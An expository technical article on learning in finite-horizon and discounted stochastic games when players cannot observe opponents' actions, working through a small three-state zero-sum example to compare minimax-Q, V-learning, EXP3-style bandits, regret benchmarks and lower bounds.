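# Learning in stochastic games without seeing the opponent's actions: V-learning and gradient methods

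## Stochastic games and what each player observes

A stochastic game models several players who act repeatedly in a situation that their actions change. At each step, the game is in one of a number of states, and the players choose their actions at the same time. The combination of their actions, called the joint action, determines each player's payoff and the probability of each possible next state. Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953). According to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, he also proved that when two players have opposed interests, there is always a pair of stationary strategies that neither player gains by abandoning, and Fink later extended the result to any number of players and any payoffs. People have since used the model for pricing, fisheries and game-playing programs. Computer scientists usually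 call it a Markov game.

In the classical theory, the players know the game. In Raghavan's survey of the discounted two-player case, for example, both players know the payoff matrices and the transition probabilities. In learning theory, players start without this knowledge and learn which actions give high payoffs by playing. In the hardest version, a player also never sees the others' actions. For example, a seller may observe the state of the market and its own revenue but never learn what discount a rival offered.

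### The model and an example

*V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) defines finite-horizon stochastic games for any number of players. Play runs in episodes of H steps, each beginning from the start state. At each step every player sees the current state, picks an action and receives a reward, and the environment draws the next state from a distribution that depends on the state, the step and the joint action. The players' rewards can be related in any way, so the model covers both cooperation and conflict. A two-player game is zero-sum if the players' rewards always sum to zero.

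A discounted game has no last step. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) studies such a game with two players, rewards between 0 and 1, and one unbroken stream of play. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, with γ below 1, so the total discounted reward cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ). One can also read γ as the probability that play continues after each step. This is close to Shapley's original model, in which games ended with probability 1, a condition that *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* later dropped.

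The calculations use a small zero-sum game with three states, X, G and B. Each player has two actions, 0 and 1. From X, the game moves to G with probability 3/4 if the players' actions match and 1/4 if they differ; otherwise it moves to B. In G, player 1 earns one unit from player 2 with probability 3/4 if their actions there match and 1/4 if they differ. Neither player earns anything in X or B. The finite-horizon version starts at X and has H = 2, so an episode is one move at X and one move at G or B. In the discounted version, G and B both lead back to X, and γ is 1/2.

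Even here, the number of states S depends on the definition. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, let S be the largest number of states at any one step, which gives S = 2. Jin and colleagues count the whole state space, which gives S = 3. Bounds that contain S can be compared only after checking which definition each one uses.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which in general may use the whole history of play and a random draw. A Markov policy uses only the current state and step, and a stationary policy uses only the current state. The players together follow a product policy if they randomize independently. A shared random draw can correlate their actions.

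### Values and best responses

Fix a policy for every player. The V-value of a state is the total reward a player can expect from that state onward. The joint Q-value is the same expectation with the current actions of all the players fixed as well. For two players, Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, links them by the Bellman equations, where a and b are the players' actions, r is player 1's expected reward and s′ is the next state:

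Qₕ(s, a, b) = rₕ(s, a, b) + E[Vₕ₊₁(s′)]

Vₕ(s) = E[Qₕ(s, a, b)], averaging over the actions the two policies produce at s

The value after step H is zero. In a discounted game with stationary policies, the value does not depend on the step, and γ multiplies the value of s′.

A best response is a policy that earns a player the most while the others keep theirs fixed. Against fixed opponents, the player faces a single-agent problem, so it always has a deterministic best response.

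In a two-player zero-sum game, player 1 can look for the policy with the highest guaranteed value, whatever player 2 does, and player 2 can look for the policy that holds player 1 to the lowest value. These two values are equal, and their common value is called the minimax value. Ding points out that this result differs from von Neumann's minimax theorem for one-shot matrix games because the V-value is not bilinear in the two policies. Player 1's probabilities at X are multiplied by its own probabilities at G. In a finite-horizon game, one can still compute the minimax value by working backwards, solving the last step as a matrix game and using its value as the payoff for reaching that step when solving the one before.

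Every matrix game in the example gives player 1 a higher payoff for a match than for a mismatch. Player 1 can guarantee the average of the two payoffs by randomising evenly, and player 2 can hold player 1 to that average the same way. So G is worth (3/4 + 1/4)/2 = 1/2 and B is worth 0. At X, a match then yields 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8 and a mismatch yields 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, so X is worth 1/4.

The discounted version has no last step to start from, so the values must satisfy all the equations at once. Mixing evenly at X leads to G half the time and to B otherwise, so V(X) = 1/2 × (V(G) + V(B))/2. In G the players gain 1/2 on average and then return to X, so V(G) = 1/2 + V(X)/2, and V(B) = V(X)/2. Substituting gives V(X) = 1/8 + V(X)/4, hence V(X) = 1/6, V(G) = 7/12 and V(B) = 1/12.

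| State | H = 2: match | H = 2: mismatch | H = 2: value | γ = 1/2: match | γ = 1/2: mismatch | γ = 1/2: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 11/48 | 5/48 | 1/6 |
| G | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 1/3 | 7/12 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

The match and mismatch columns hold player 1's joint Q-values when both players play optimally afterwards.

### Equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is a product policy in which every player's policy is a best response to the others'. In the example, both players randomise evenly at X and at G, and can choose any actions at B. Learned policies only approximate an equilibrium, so we need to measure how far they are from one. For two-player zero-sum games, the usual measure is the duality gap, the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response. Ding measures it from the start state, while Zhang takes the worst case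 over all states.

Suppose player 1 always plays 0 and player 2 randomises evenly in the two-step game. Player 1 earns 1/4 on average and cannot gain by changing strategy. But player 2 could switch to always playing 1, which would cut player 1's average earnings to 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The duality gap is therefore 3/16, even though player 1's average earnings equal the minimax value.

Computing a Nash equilibrium is generally intractable outside the two-player zero-sum case (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*), so theorists also use two weaker notions that permit shared randomness. Both can be described with a mediator who draws a joint action and privately tells each player its part. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium (CE) if no player can gain by changing its recommended actions, even knowing the recommendation and the history of play.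 It is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) if no player can gain by deciding beforehand to ignore the mediator and play its own policy. Every Nash equilibrium is a CE, and every CE is a CCE.

Rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, shows the difference between a CCE and a CE. Suppose the mediator chooses uniformly among the six outcomes in which the players show different signs. Each player then earns 0 on average. A player who ignores the mediator also earns 0 on average, because the opponent's sign is equally likely to be any of the three, so this distribution is a CCE. It is not a CE, because a player told "rock" knows that the opponent is equally likely to have paper or scissors, and can earn 1/2 on average by switching to scissors.

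### Knowing the rules and seeing the actions

Whether a player knows the rewards and transition probabilities is separate from whether it sees the other players' actions after each move, but the terms for the two are easily confused. Tian and colleagues call a game "informed" if the learner sees the opponents' actions and "unknown" if it does not. They stress that both words describe what the learner observes; in either case it starts without knowing the transitions. Zhang uses "unknown" for Markov games in which the players do not know the rewards and transitions. Zhang's players also cannot see each other's actions, a condition called "uncoupled". "Decentralised" usually implies hidden actions too. Ito, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback*, propose "informed" and "uninformed" for feedback with and without the opponents' actions, and remark that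 earlier work rarely addressed the difference. Of the eight papers on Markov games that they sort, four let the learner see the opponents' actions and four do not.

A paper's formal set-up may let players observe more than its algorithm uses, so it is safer to check the algorithm. For convenience, Jin and colleagues let players observe one another's actions in their definitions, but they explain in a footnote that their algorithm, V-learning, does not need this information.

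In the example, player 1 cannot work out the opponent's action from anything it sees. If it plays 0 at X against an opponent who randomises evenly, and the game moves to G, the probability that their actions matched is only 3/4. A reward in G is equally ambiguous, and in B the opponent's action has no effect. Player 1 also knows player 2's reward because the game is zero-sum, but that reward is the negative of its own and gives it no new information.

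Knowing the transition probabilities would help player 1 infer the opponent's strategy. Suppose that over many episodes player 1 reaches G in 5/8 of the cases after playing 0 and in 3/8 after playing 1. If player 1 knows the probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, it can conclude that the opponent plays 0 three times in four. Without knowing them it cannot, because the same frequencies would arise in a different game, with probabilities 5/8 and 3/8, against an opponent who always plays 0. This is why Tian and colleagues say that a learner who does not see the opponent's actions cannot recover the transition function, even from infinitely many episodes.

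The state, by contrast, is public throughout this line of work. Both players in the example see whether they have landed in G or B. This is a substantial assumption, and *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) drops it. In that paper, each player sees only its own local state, action and payoff. To compensate, the model requires that a player's local state depend only on that player's own past state and action, and that players affect one another only through rewards. Jin and colleagues do not cover partly hidden states, and a card game with concealed hands is likewise not a game of the kind defined above.

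### Adversarial bandits

A player that cannot see the opponent's actions can still track the results of its own. The theory of adversarial bandits studies this situation without states. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) classifies such problems by the feedback the learner receives and by how the losses are generated. With full information, the learner sees the loss of every action after choosing one, while with bandit feedback it sees only the loss of the chosen action. The losses may come from a fixed distribution or be arbitrary. An adversarial bandit problem has bandit feedback and arbitrary losses.

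Regret measures the learner's performance as its total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight. Game theory calls this external regret, and learners in games can also aim at weaker benchmarks, such as the minimax value. The comparison uses the losses that occurred and ignores how an opponent would have reacted if the learner had always played that single action.

*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) explains why a learner needs randomness against an adversary. If the learner chose between two actions by a deterministic rule, the adversary could predict each choice and assign it a loss of 1 and the other action a loss of 0. The learner would then incur a loss of 1 in every round, while the better fixed action would incur it in at most half of them.

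The standard remedy is exponential weights, known in its bandit form as EXP3. *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (Sato and Ito, 2025) describes it for K actions, T rounds and losses between 0 and 1. Every action starts with weight 1, and the learner picks each action with probability proportional to its weight. It then multiplies the chosen action's weight by exp(−η × loss/p), where p is the probability with which it chose that action and the learning rate η is √(2 ln K/(KT)). The other weights stay the same. Dividing by p makes up for the rounds in which the learner did not try the action. The estimated loss is loss/p with probability p and 0 otherwise, so on average it equals the true loss.

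Player 1 can update its probabilities without using the opponent's action. For example, suppose state G is repeated on its own for 100 rounds, and player 1's loss is 1 when it gets no payment and 0 when it does. With K = 2 and T = 100, η is about 0.083. Player 1 starts with probability 1/2 on each action, plays 0 and gets nothing. The estimated loss of action 0 is 1/(1/2) = 2, so its weight falls to about 0.847 and its probability to about 0.458. Next, player 1 plays 1 and gets paid, so the probabilities stay the same. It then plays 1 again and gets nothing. The estimated loss of action 1 is 1/0.542, about 1.85, so the probability of action 0 rises to about 0.497.

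Sato and Ito give a bound of √2 × √(TK ln K) on expected regret. Over 100 rounds that is about 16.7, or 0.17 a round, which is of little use when a match and a mismatch differ by 1/2. Over 10,000 rounds it is about 0.017 a round. The bound holds even if the opponent adapts to all previous rounds, provided it commits to its action before the learner's random draw, as simultaneous moves require. Ito and colleagues therefore treat a repeated zero-sum matrix game, seen from one player's side, as an adversarial bandit.

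For G this gives a lower bound on player 1's expected average payment. Whatever the opponent does, the expected payments of the two actions sum to 1 in each round, so the better fixed action averages at least 1/2, the minimax value. Over 10,000 rounds player 1 expects to average at most 0.017 less than that. Against an opponent who plays 0 three times in four, the better action averages 5/8, and player 1 gets close to it. State X is harder because the value of an action there includes what happens afterwards in G or B, and player 1 has to estimate that while both players are still changing how they play. V-learning runs a bandit algorithm at every state and provides this estimate.

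## Why Q-learning needs the opponent's action

The best-known way to estimate what an action is worth, counting everything that follows it, is Q-learning. Watkins proposed it in 1989 for a single agent in an unchanging environment. The agent keeps a table with an entry q(s, a) for every state and action. When it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it changes that one entry:

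q(s, a) ← (1 − α) q(s, a) + α (r + γ max q(s′, a′))

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available at s′, and α is a step size between 0 and 1. The update moves the entry towards the target r + γ max q(s′, a′). The agent does not need to know the transition probabilities, because the environment samples each s′ from them and many small steps average over the samples. As Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang explain in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021), the table converges to the optimal values if the agent updates every entry infinitely often and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The theorem assumes that rewards and transitions depend only on the state and the agent's own action, but in a game they also depend on the opponent's action.

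### Tables over joint actions

Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, adapted Q-learning to two-player zero-sum games by adding the opponent's action b to the table. The resulting algorithm, minimax-Q, uses the update

Q(s, a, b) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, b) + α (r + γ V(s′))

Here V(s′) is the minimax value of the matrix game whose payoffs are the current entries at s′. After each update, the algorithm uses a linear program to solve the matrix game at s again, which gives both V(s) and the probability of playing each action there.

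At G in the discounted example, the correct entries are 5/6 for a match and 1/3 for a mismatch. Player 1 looks for the probability p of playing 0 that makes v as large as possible, subject to

5/6 × p + 1/3 × (1 − p) ≥ v, in case player 2 plays 0

1/3 × p + 5/6 × (1 − p) ≥ v, in case player 2 plays 1

The solution is p = 1/2 and v = 7/12.

In minimax-Q, the player must know the opponent's action b to choose which Q-table entry to update. The player also needs separate entries for each b to solve the matrix game, because the linear program has one constraint for every action the opponent might take.

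Minimax-Q converges to the equilibrium values if every state and every joint action keeps occurring. Littman had no proof of this in 1994 and worked out the conditions later with Szepesvári, according to his *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* (2019). The retrospective also notes that, in practice, an uncooperative opponent can keep play within a small part of the state space, so the learner plays badly everywhere else.

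Bai, Jin and Yu (2020), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, handle exploration in the finite-horizon game by prescribing how both players act. Their algorithm, optimistic Nash Q-learning, keeps a table of upper estimates and a table of lower estimates over joint actions for every step. On the t-th visit to an entry, the update adds a bonus proportional to √(H³/t) to the upper target and subtracts it from the lower one. Rarely tried joint actions therefore keep high upper estimates and low lower estimates, which gives both players a reason to try them. The step size is (H + 1)/(H + t), so with H = 2 the first three visits get step sizes of 1, 3/4 and 3/5, compared with 1, 1/2 and 1/3 for a plain average. The larger step sizes favour recent targets, which use better estimates of the next step's value.

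Player 1 maximises over a table of upper estimates while player 2 minimises over a table of lower ones, so the payoffs in the matrix game no longer sum to zero and a Nash equilibrium may be intractable to compute. Bai and colleagues instead compute a coarse correlated equilibrium, which a linear program finds in polynomial time, and both players draw their actions from it. Each player needs the opponent's action even after training. To play the final policy, a player looks up the earlier visits to the current state and joint action, draws one at random, and continues with the policy from that episode.

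### What hidden actions conceal

Suppose player 1 sees only the state, its own action and its own reward. It plays 0 at X in the discounted game and arrives in G. With correct values for G and B, the target is 1/2 × 7/12 = 7/24, but player 1 cannot tell whether to update Q(X, 0, 0) or Q(X, 0, 1). The correct values of these entries are 11/48 and 5/48, respectively.

The learner could guess the opponent's action from the next state, treating every move to G as a match and every move to B as a mismatch. The match entry then tends to 7/24 and the mismatch entry to 1/24. The gap between them is 1/4, twice the true gap of 1/8, so the table exaggerates the opponent's influence. The learner could instead update both entries every time, but they would then tend to the same number, and the index b would make no difference.

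More data would not help. As the earlier example with frequencies of 5/8 and 3/8 showed, when the opponent keeps to a single mix, more than one game can fit how often player 1 reaches G after each of its own actions. An opponent who varies its mix need not reveal which game is being played, even though each new mix supplies two more frequencies and only one more unknown. Let y be the probability that player 2 plays 0 at X, and suppose y varies between 1/4 and 3/4. The game then moves to G with probability 1/4 + y/2 after player 1 plays 0, and 3/4 − y/2 after it plays 1. In the other game from that example, with probabilities 5/8 for a match and 3/8 for a mismatch, let player 2 play 0 with probability 2y − 1/2. Both frequencies are then the same as in the first game for every y. Every history that player 1 could see is equally likely in the two games, so no statistical method can separate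 them.

This ambiguity can lower the player's payoff. Suppose that while player 1 explores the two-step game, player 2 plays 0 at X three times in four, so player 1 finds frequencies of 5/8 and 3/8. These frequencies also fit a game in which player 2 has no influence at X. In that game, player 1 should always play 0, which is worth 5/8 × 1/2 = 5/16. In the original game, the same policy earns only 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 once player 2 switches to 1, which is half the minimax value of 1/4.

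Suppose player 1 commits to playing 0 at X with probability p, where p is at least 1/2. In the original game, player 2 can then hold player 1's value to p/4 − 1/8 below the minimax value. In the game where player 2 has no influence, the shortfall is 1/8 − p/8. The larger shortfall is smallest at p = 2/3, where both equal 1/24. Any smaller p, including those below 1/2, does worse in the second game. So however long player 1 explores, any policy it then fixes can lose at least 1/24 per episode in one of the games. When actions are hidden, explore-then-commit algorithms, which gather data first and then settle on a policy, therefore have regret against the minimax value that grows in proportion to the number of episodes, which is why Tian and colleagues rule them out.

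If player 1 could see the opponent's actions, it could count the moves to G separately for each joint action, and the frequencies would settle at 3/4 and 1/4.

### A table over one's own actions

The obvious fix is to drop the opponent's action b and run ordinary Q-learning on q(s, a). For fixed policies, q(s, a) is the joint Q-value averaged over the opponent's mixed strategy. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2023) calls this the local q-function. If the opponent never changes policy, Q-learning finds a best response.

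But opponents change, so the table below gives the average target at X in the two-step game for different values of y, with G held at its minimax value of 1/2.

| Probability y that player 2 plays 0 at X | Target for action 0 | Target for action 1 | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 5/16 | 3/16 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | either |
| 1/4 | 3/16 | 5/16 | 1 |
| 0 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1 |

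The targets at X, and so player 1's estimates there, also shift when player 2 changes its play only at G. If player 2 always plays 0 at G, player 1's best reply earns 3/4, and the target for action 0 at X with y = 3/4 rises from 5/16 to 5/8 × 3/4 = 15/32.

A greedy player can be exploited even when its estimates are perfect. If y = 3/4, its table correctly favours action 0, but the entries are 5/16 and 3/16 whether player 2 can reverse that advantage or has no influence at all. A player who acts greedily on these entries plays 0 every time. If it also settles on 0 at G, player 2 can cut its average to 1/16 by always playing 1, as in the duality-gap example. If both players learn this way, player 1 then switches to 1 to match, player 2 switches to 0 to avoid matching, and the cycle repeats.

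Learning can also fail when neither player needs to randomise. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites a result that Condon proved in 1990 for games in which only one player acts in each state and rewards come only at the end. These games have deterministic optimal policies, yet if each player repeatedly computes a best response to the other, or independently improves its own policy, the two can cycle without approaching equilibrium. This can happen even when they know their exact Q-values against the opponent's current policy, so better estimation alone would not prevent it.

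Littman tested own-action Q-learning against minimax-Q on a simplified game of soccer. Two players move at the same time on a four-by-five grid, and each can step in four directions or stand still. An attacker has to randomise, because a defender can block any fixed choice indefinitely. Littman trained two policies with each algorithm for a million steps, one against a random opponent and one against another learner of the same kind. All four policies won more than 99% of their games against random play.

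Littman then froze each policy and used Q-learning to train a challenger against it. The minimax-Q policies won 35.0% and 37.5% of games against their challengers, and the own-action policies won none. The game was fair, so fully converged minimax-Q policies should have broken even, which means these had not finished converging. Against a hand-built opponent, the own-action policy trained against another learner won 76.3% of its games, more than either minimax-Q policy. Littman attributed this to luck, because the policy's defence happened to suit that opponent perfectly.

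The experiment does not isolate the effect of hiding the opponent's action, because ordinary Q-learning also produces deterministic policies. Critics of the design asked why a learner should stop adapting before the test. Littman accepted in the retrospective that separating learning from testing was awkward, but still thought it reasonable to want a fixed policy that is hard to exploit. The original paper also warned that a devious opponent could teach an adapting player bad habits and then punish them. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that learning only from one's own actions sometimes performs satisfactorily in practice, although in theory it can fail.

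### The price of a joint table

Seeing the opponent's actions removes the ambiguity but leaves a large table to fill. Each update changes one entry, so the players must sample every joint action separately. Bai and colleagues prove that optimistic Nash Q-learning finds policies with a duality gap of at most ε after about H⁵SAB/ε² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states in the whole state space. They compare this with a lower bound of order H³S(A + B)/ε² for any algorithm. In the example, AB and A + B are both 4, but they are 100 and 20 when each player has ten actions, and 10,000 and 200 when each has a hundred.

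Building a model of the game does not remove the product AB. Jin and colleagues, whose S also counts the whole state space, cite a model-based method for two players that needs about H³SAB/ε² episodes, which improves the dependence on H. For more players, the corresponding method needs about H⁴S²/ε² episodes times the product of all the players' action counts. When computation has to be efficient, it is designed to find a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium.

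With ten players and ten actions each, the product of the action counts is 10¹⁰. At eight bytes per number, a joint table for a single state and step would take 80 gigabytes. Trying each joint action once in that state and step, at a thousand visits per second, would take almost four months. Ten separate tables, one for each player's own actions, would hold 100 numbers in total. V-learning does not need the joint table, and its bound does not contain the product of the action counts.

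### Own-action values with a slower estimate

Some Q-style methods work without the opponent's action, but they change the update. Ozdaglar and colleagues begin with a repeated two-player matrix game. Even there, plain updates of own-action values are not guaranteed to converge, partly because the player updates the values of its preferred actions more often. One remedy combines a smoothed choice of actions with larger update steps for rarely chosen ones.

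The player picks each action with probability proportional to exp(q/τ), where τ > 0 is the temperature. It divides the step size by the probability of the action it took, so that all entries are updated at the same rate on average. With q-values of 5/16 and 3/16 and τ = 1/8, the player chooses the better action about 73% of the time, so small changes in the estimates no longer switch its policy entirely from one action to the other. However, the players then aim for an equilibrium of smoothed choices, which only approximates a Nash equilibrium.

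Seeing the opponent's action makes a difference even in matrix games, which have no transitions to learn. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) compares guarantees for the players' current strategies after t rounds, rather than for an average of their past strategies. When actions are hidden, earlier algorithms guarantee a duality gap that shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/8) or, in later work, t^(−1/5). At the t^(−1/5) rate, guaranteeing a gap ten times smaller takes 100,000 times as many rounds. When actions are visible, the paper proves that the best possible rate is achievable, up to logarithmic factors. The slower rates belong to particular algorithms, so some of the difference may come from the methods rather than the missing information.

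With several states, the target contains the value of the next state, which changes as both players learn. Each player can store that value separately, as v(s′), and update it in much smaller steps than the own-action values. The payoffs at each state then change little while a player adjusts to the opponent's current mixed strategy, so play there resembles a repeated matrix game. The slow estimate has one entry per state and is not indexed by actions, so a player can maintain it from its own rewards and the states it visits. *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (Sayin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proves convergence for a method of this kind, and *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin, 2026) extends the approach to games in which all players share the same payoff.

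## Choosing a guarantee that can be reached

Before choosing an algorithm, a designer has to know who controls the other players, because that determines which guarantees are available. Tian and colleagues separate two cases. In self-play, one designer runs every player, often in a simulator, and only the final policies matter. In the online setting, the designer runs one player against opponents who may do anything, and performance in every episode matters. A firm that trains a pricing strategy against copies of itself is using self-play, but it moves to the online setting once it sells against real rivals.

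### When one designer controls every player

The usual measure for self-play is sample complexity, the number of episodes the players need before they can output policies with a duality gap of at most ε. For example, the bound for optimistic Nash Q-learning is H⁵SAB/ε² episodes, so halving ε quadruples the bound. Losses during training do not count, so the players can try bad actions freely.

Guarantees also differ in which policy they cover. Suppose that over K episodes, each player earns at most R less in total than its best fixed policy would have earned against the policies its opponent used. After training, each player draws one of its K policies at random at the start of every episode. Player 1's best reply to player 2's mixture then earns at most R/K more per episode than player 1 averaged in training, and player 2's best reply to player 1's mixture leaves player 1 at most R/K below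 that average. The two mixtures therefore have a duality gap of at most 2R/K, as Bai and colleagues point out, which is 0.02 when R = 100 and K = 10,000.

The players must keep the policy they draw for the whole episode. In a matrix game, this is the same as averaging the action probabilities, but with several states it is not. In the two-step example, suppose player 1 has one policy that always plays 0 and another that always plays 1. Averaging their probabilities at each state gives even randomisation, which guarantees 1/4. Drawing one of the two policies for the whole episode guarantees only 3/16, because player 2 can play 0 at X and 1 at G. Player 1 then either reaches G with probability 3/4 and receives the reward there with probability 1/4, or these probabilities are swapped. The standard argument for averaging requires the value function to be convex in one player's policy and concave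 in the other's. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Last-iterate Convergence of Decentralized Optimistic Gradient Descent/Ascent*, trace the problem to the value function not having this shape.

Even a good average is little evidence of what the players are doing at any one moment. Suppose state G is repeated and both players adjust their mixed strategies by small gradient steps. Player 1 moves towards the action player 2 favours, player 2 moves away from the action player 1 favours, and their strategies circle around even randomisation without settling there. When player 1 plays 0 with probability 0.9 and player 2 mixes evenly, player 2 could cut player 1's average payment from 0.5 to 0.3, so the current duality gap is 0.2. Bowling and Veloso (2001), in *Convergence of Gradient Dynamics with a Variable Learning Rate*, credit Singh, Kearns and Mansour with showing that, in a restricted class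 of repeated matrix games, average payoffs converge under gradient learning but strategies need not.

A last-iterate guarantee covers the players' current policies. Wei and colleagues prove both an average guarantee and a last-iterate guarantee for their method in discounted games. The first bounds the average duality gap over T iterations by a quantity that shrinks like √(log T/T), if the players' gradient estimates are exact. An average gap of 0.01 means that at least half of the iterates have a gap of at most 0.02, but the last one may not be among them. The second bounds the distance between the final policies and the set of equilibria, but its constant depends on the game and can make the bound very loose. Last-iterate convergence matters most when the players earn real rewards while they learn. It also leaves each player with a single Markov policy, so the players don't need to store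 all their past policies.

### Three benchmarks for a single player

Now suppose the designer controls only player 1. Let μₖ and νₖ be the two players' policies in episode k, V(μ, ν) player 1's expected reward in an episode, and V* the minimax value from the start state. Each kind of regret subtracts what player 1 earned from a different benchmark:

External regret = max over μ of Σₖ V(μ, νₖ) − Σₖ V(μₖ, νₖ)

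Nash-value regret = K V* − Σₖ V(μₖ, νₖ)

Empirical Nash-value regret = K W₁ − Σₖ V(μₖ, νₖ)

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, introduced the last of these. W₁ is the value from the start state of a game in which the opponent, at each state, may use only the mixes it in fact used there. As with the minimax value, one computes it backwards from the last step:

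Wₕ(s) = max over p of min over k of E[r + Wₕ₊₁(s′)]

Player 1 draws its action from p, the opponent draws its action from νₖ at state s and step h, and W is zero after step H. The minimum over the K episodes is taken separately at each state, so the opponent in this imagined game can use its mixed strategy from one episode at X and its mixed strategy from another episode at G.

Suppose player 2 always plays 0 in the two-step game. Player 1's best fixed policy is also to play 0 everywhere. It reaches G with probability 3/4 and receives a reward there with probability 3/4, so its average return is 9/16. Player 2 uses only one policy, so W₁ is also 9/16. The minimax value is 1/4. The table gives the regret per episode for three possible policies for player 1.

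| Player 1's policy | Average reward | External regret | Empirical Nash-value regret | Nash-value regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise evenly | 1/4 | 5/16 | 5/16 | 0 |
| Always 0 | 9/16 | 0 | 0 | −5/16 |
| Always 1 | 1/16 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/16 |

In general, external regret is at least as large as empirical Nash-value regret, which is at least as large as Nash-value regret. The policy that attains W₁ earns at least W₁ against every νₖ, so the best fixed policy in hindsight does at least as well. W₁ is at least V* because the opponent has fewer options than in the game that defines V*. An upper bound on any of these regrets therefore also bounds the smaller ones.

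External regret also depends on which policies the learner is compared with. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) describes a game with one state in which player 1 gets a reward only for matching the opponent's final action in the episode. The opponent plays a fresh sequence of H coin flips each episode, so player 1 can expect only 1/2. But unless the number of episodes is very large compared with 2^H, a policy chosen after seeing all the sequences could use the earlier flips in each episode to predict the last one. Every learner has large regret against such a policy, even though the flips were unpredictable during play. For this reason, the comparison is usually with Markov policies.

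### Why hidden actions put low external regret out of reach

External regret is the standard benchmark for bandits, and EXP3 keeps it small there. With several states and hidden actions, Tian and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do so without an enormous number of episodes. For every H of at least 2 and every K, they construct a zero-sum game in which the worst-case external regret is at least of order

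min(√(2^H K), K)

The game is small, with at most two states per step, two actions for the learner and four for the opponent.

The proof uses a game with a code hidden from the learner. Each episode passes through H layers of two states, labelled 0 and 1. In each layer, one state is live and the other is dead, and the labels do not show which. Two strings of H bits, the code C and the mask M, determine what happens. Tian and colleagues call them X and Y, but they are renamed here to avoid confusion with state X. C is the same in every episode, while M is a fresh sequence of coin flips each time. The h-th bit of M is the label of the live state in layer h.

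From a live state, the correct action is the h-th bit of C if the label is 0, and the opposite bit if the label is 1. The correct action leads to the live state in the next layer, and the wrong one leads to the dead state. From a dead state, every action leads to another dead state. With C = 101, a learner that passes through labels 0, 1, 1 has to play 1, 1, 0, and one that passes through 1, 0, 0 has to play 0, 0, 1. The episode begins in a live or a dead state with equal probability. At the end, the learner gets a reward with probability 1/2 + ε if it is still in a live state, and 1/2 − ε otherwise.

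Following the code is the best policy in every episode, whatever the mask, so it counts as a fixed policy. It gets a reward half the time on average. A policy with any wrong bits gets a reward with probability 1/2 − ε, however many bits are wrong. Only the final reward gives the learner information about the code, because the next label is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the learner does.

The opponent simulates all of this in a game whose rules never change. From any state, its action 1 keeps the label the same in the next layer and its action 2 flips it, whatever the learner plays. Action 3 keeps the label if the learner plays 0 and flips it if the learner plays 1, and action 4 does the opposite. The opponent knows C and M. In a dead state, it uses action 1 or 2 to force the next dead label. In a live state, it uses action 3 or 4 so that only the learner's correct action leads to the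 next live label. For instance, if C = 101 and M = 011, the learner in the live state of layer 1 sees label 0 and must play 1 to reach the live label 1. The opponent arranges this by playing action 3. The opponent also controls the odds of the final reward.

The last step is a reduction to a bandit with 2^H arms, one for each possible code. The arm for the true code gives a reward with probability 1/2, and every other arm does so with probability 1/2 − ε. Any learner for the game can be turned into an algorithm for this bandit. The algorithm shows the learner random labels, records its H actions, works out which code they imply, pulls that arm and passes the result back as the final reward. The learner receives the same observations as in the game, so its regret in the game cannot be lower than that of the best bandit algorithm.

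It takes about 1/ε² pulls to notice that an arm is better by ε, so searching 2^H arms takes about 2^H/ε² episodes. If ε = √(2^H/K), the search takes all K episodes and the learner loses about ε in each, for a total regret of about √(2^H K). If K is smaller than about 2^H, the proof caps ε at 1/4, and the regret grows in proportion to K. With H = 20 and 100 million episodes, the bound is still about 0.1 per episode, ignoring constants.

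Sublinear external regret is therefore possible only when K is exponentially large in H. Liu, Luo and colleagues note that one crude way to get it is to treat every deterministic policy as an arm and run a bandit algorithm over them. With two states per step, two actions and H = 20, that makes 2⁴⁰ arms, about a trillion. The lower bound does not apply to self-play, where no player is trying to hide a code.

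### Barriers of information and computation

This construction works only because the actions are hidden. If the learner saw the opponent play action 1 or 2, it would know that it was in a dead state, and it could find the code one bit at a time. But Liu, Wang and Jin prove that even when actions are visible, external regret can be at least of order min(K, 2^H) in a game of constant size, against an opponent whose policy is fixed but depends on the history of the episode. In their game, the learner and the opponent take turns deciding what happens. The opponent chooses the next state based on everything so far, so its memory works like a hidden state of the environment.

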